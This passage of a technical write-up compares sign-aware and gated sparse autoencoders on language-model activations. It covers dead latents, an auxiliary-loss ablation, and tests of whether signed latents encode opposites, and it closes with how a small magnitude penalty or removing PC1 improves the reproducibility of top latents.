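| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −34.9 points | −0.008 | −26.2 points |
| Pythia-1B, residual | +0.0005 | −54.3 points | +0.0001 | −1.9 points |
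| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −82.0 points | +0.013 | −51.8 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −62.2 points | −0.006 | −56.8 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual | −0.001 | −41.3 points | −0.002 | +10.2 points |

The two SAEs reconstruct about equally well, with the sign-aware SAE slightly better on MLP outputs. To reach 75% loss recovered on Pythia's MLP output, it needs an L0 of 50.4, compared with 58.8 for the wider gated SAE. On attention outputs, the gated SAE's R² is up to 0.025 higher at high L0.

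The difference in dead latents is much larger, but part of it comes from width alone. On both residual streams, halving the gated SAE's width reduces its share of dead latents by more than 50 percentage points, without any signed latents. The equal-width comparison is therefore fairer, and it shows clear benefits only on MLP and attention outputs.

The sign-aware SAE matches the gated SAE with half as many latents in total, but on Pythia's MLP output it has about twice as many live ones. About 74% of the wider gated SAE's latents are dead there, which leaves about 8,600 live, while the sign-aware SAE has over 16,300 live latents.

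The gated baseline may not have been strong. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' tests on Pythia-2.8B's MLP outputs, most gated SAEs four times as wide kept over 90% of their latents alive. The Amazon team's baseline had to use its decoder directions in the encoder, unlike the original. The baseline also trained on about 58 million activation vectors, counting repeats, compared with 1.6 billion in the earlier Pythia tests. The team tuned the sign-aware SAE's starting thresholds for each site, a setting the baseline lacks.

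The baseline gated SAE had another fault on Pythia's MLP output. Raising λ should make an SAE sparser, but the full-width gated SAE became denser after λ ≈ 0.0031, with L0 rising from about 14 to between 19 and 21. This happened with all three seeds, while the full-width sign-aware SAE's L0 fell with each increase in λ. The comparison at an L0 of 64 is well above the range where this happened.

The sign-aware SAE had a more serious failure. With 32,768 latents on SmolLM3's residual stream, R² fell as low as −4.3, far worse than always outputting the average activation vector. The collapse began within a few steps of when the thresholds started to train. Changing the warm-up period or the auxiliary weight did not help, and all 12 follow-up runs collapsed. The team prevented the collapse by resetting the thresholds of dead latents whenever it resampled those latents. All 24 gated SAE runs at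 this site were stable.

### What happens without the auxiliary loss

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tests full-width SAEs at Pythia's MLP output without the auxiliary loss, which the original ablations had kept. Loss recovered fell from 0.785 in the complete design to 0.27, and 98% of latents died. The two loss-recovered figures are at different sparsities, because no value of λ brought the SAE without the auxiliary loss above an L0 of about 2. This failure to reach a useful L0 is a clearer result than the drop in loss recovered, and it fits Rohin Shah's explanation of why the gate needs a reconstruction task.

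The exact weight of the auxiliary loss matters much less. In half-width SAEs, weights of 0.3, 1 and 3 gave R² values within 0.001 of each other at the same L0. Changing the weight did change the L0 that each λ produced, as expected from the one-latent example.

The two sides also don't need separate thresholds and scales. Because β can shift the centre of the dead zone, only its width matters, so one threshold can replace two without changing what the SAE can compute. An SAE with one threshold and one scale per latent had an R² of 0.7193, compared with 0.7169 for the version with separate ones for each side. The team recommends the simpler version.

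### The two sides rarely mean opposite things

The pressure example suggests that a signed latent should represent a concept and its opposite. To test this, the team sampled 150 latents that fire on both sides. Two language models described the text that activated each side, without being told which kind of SAE the latent came from, and then judged how the sides were related.

The judges agreed on a verdict for 135 latents and found a clear opposition between the two sides in only two of them (1.5%). One of these fired on concrete, countable plural nouns on one side and abstract ones on the other. The judges found the sides unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for randomly paired latents (65%) and for pairs of ordinary gated latents with nearly opposite directions (63%).

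The training loss favours pairing features whose directions are opposite, whatever the features mean, so it gives no reason to expect the pairs to be opposites we can name. Two features in exactly opposite directions can share a latent without losing any squared strength, while two perpendicular features lose half of theirs.

The two sides of a signed latent do have opposite effects on the language model. The team pushed each latent to a strongly positive value and then a strongly negative one, and compared the changes in the model's next-token predictions. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite changes, the average was 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, and nearly opposite pairs of gated latents between −0.38 and −0.71, so in both cases the two changes tended to affect the predictions in the same way. A signed latent can therefore be used to shift the model's predictions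 in opposite directions, even when nobody can identify what the latent controls.

### Is it safe to leave the magnitudes unpenalised?

The gated design removes the penalty from the magnitudes to prevent shrinkage, but Delisle and Tan found a case where a small penalty on the magnitudes helps.

Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. These can put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In a study of ten models, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

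An SAE can reconstruct PC1 in many ways. It can use one latent pointing along PC1 with an activation of a, or two latents tilted 60° to either side, each with an activation of a, whose sideways parts cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, but the activations add up to a in the first case and 2a in the second, so an L1 penalty on the magnitudes favours the single latent. Without that penalty, little favours the single latent, and training from different random seeds can produce different sets of tilted latents.

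These tilted latents also look very important, because switching off one of the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which damages the language model's predictions. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by this damage and checked whether the top 50 reappeared in SAEs trained from other seeds. They counted a latent as shared if the other SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The table gives the percentage shared for four of the five designs, at a target L0 of about 64.

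| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
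| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

The reproducibility of gated SAEs is the least predictable. On some models they are about as reproducible as ReLU SAEs, but on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B they are barely more reproducible than TopK SAEs. A small change in settings can move them between these two levels. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate's penalty coefficient from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%, while L0 fell from about 70 to 58. The Qwen figure is uncertain because one of its three gated runs diverged.

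To test whether the unpenalised magnitudes were responsible, Delisle and Tan added a penalty of β times the sum of the final activations to the gated loss on GPT-2. The last column gives the share of variance outside PC1 that the SAE does not explain.

| β | Parameters the new penalty trains | Top 50 shared | L0 | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 11% | 56.8 | 15.7% |
| 0.03 | All | 57% | 56.0 | 15.2% |
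| 0.1 | All | 92% | 55.1 | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | All | 98% | 59.9 | 14.6% |
| 1 | All | 93% | 65.2 | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | Only the magnitude bias and scale | 89% | 54.9 | 14.7% |
| 0.1 | Only the shared encoder directions | 10% | 55.0 | 14.8% |

The penalty worked when it trained only b_mag and r_mag, the two sets of parameters that the original design exempts from it. Using it to train only the shared directions had no effect on sharing. This is good evidence that the missing magnitude penalty caused the instability on GPT-2. Reconstruction also improved, and at β = 0.1 the SAE used slightly fewer active latents.

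Any penalty on the magnitudes brings back some shrinkage, so γ should fall below 1. But the penalty these SAEs needed was small, with a β of 0.1, less than a fiftieth of the gate's coefficient of 5.6. The lower error suggests that any shrinkage did little harm.

Another remedy leaves the magnitudes unpenalised and instead removes PC1 from the activation vectors before they reach the SAE, then adds it back to the reconstruction. When Delisle and Tan did this, sharing in gated SAEs rose from 11% to 92% on GPT-2 and from 15% to 92% on Pythia-6.9B. The original gated loss can therefore produce reproducible top latents on these models when the SAE does not have to reconstruct PC1.

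PC1 can also hide reconstruction errors. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The same problem could affect the sign-aware tests on residual streams, where the designs differed by at most 0.002 in R². If massive activations dominate the variance there, the designs could differ much more in the rest of the activation vector.
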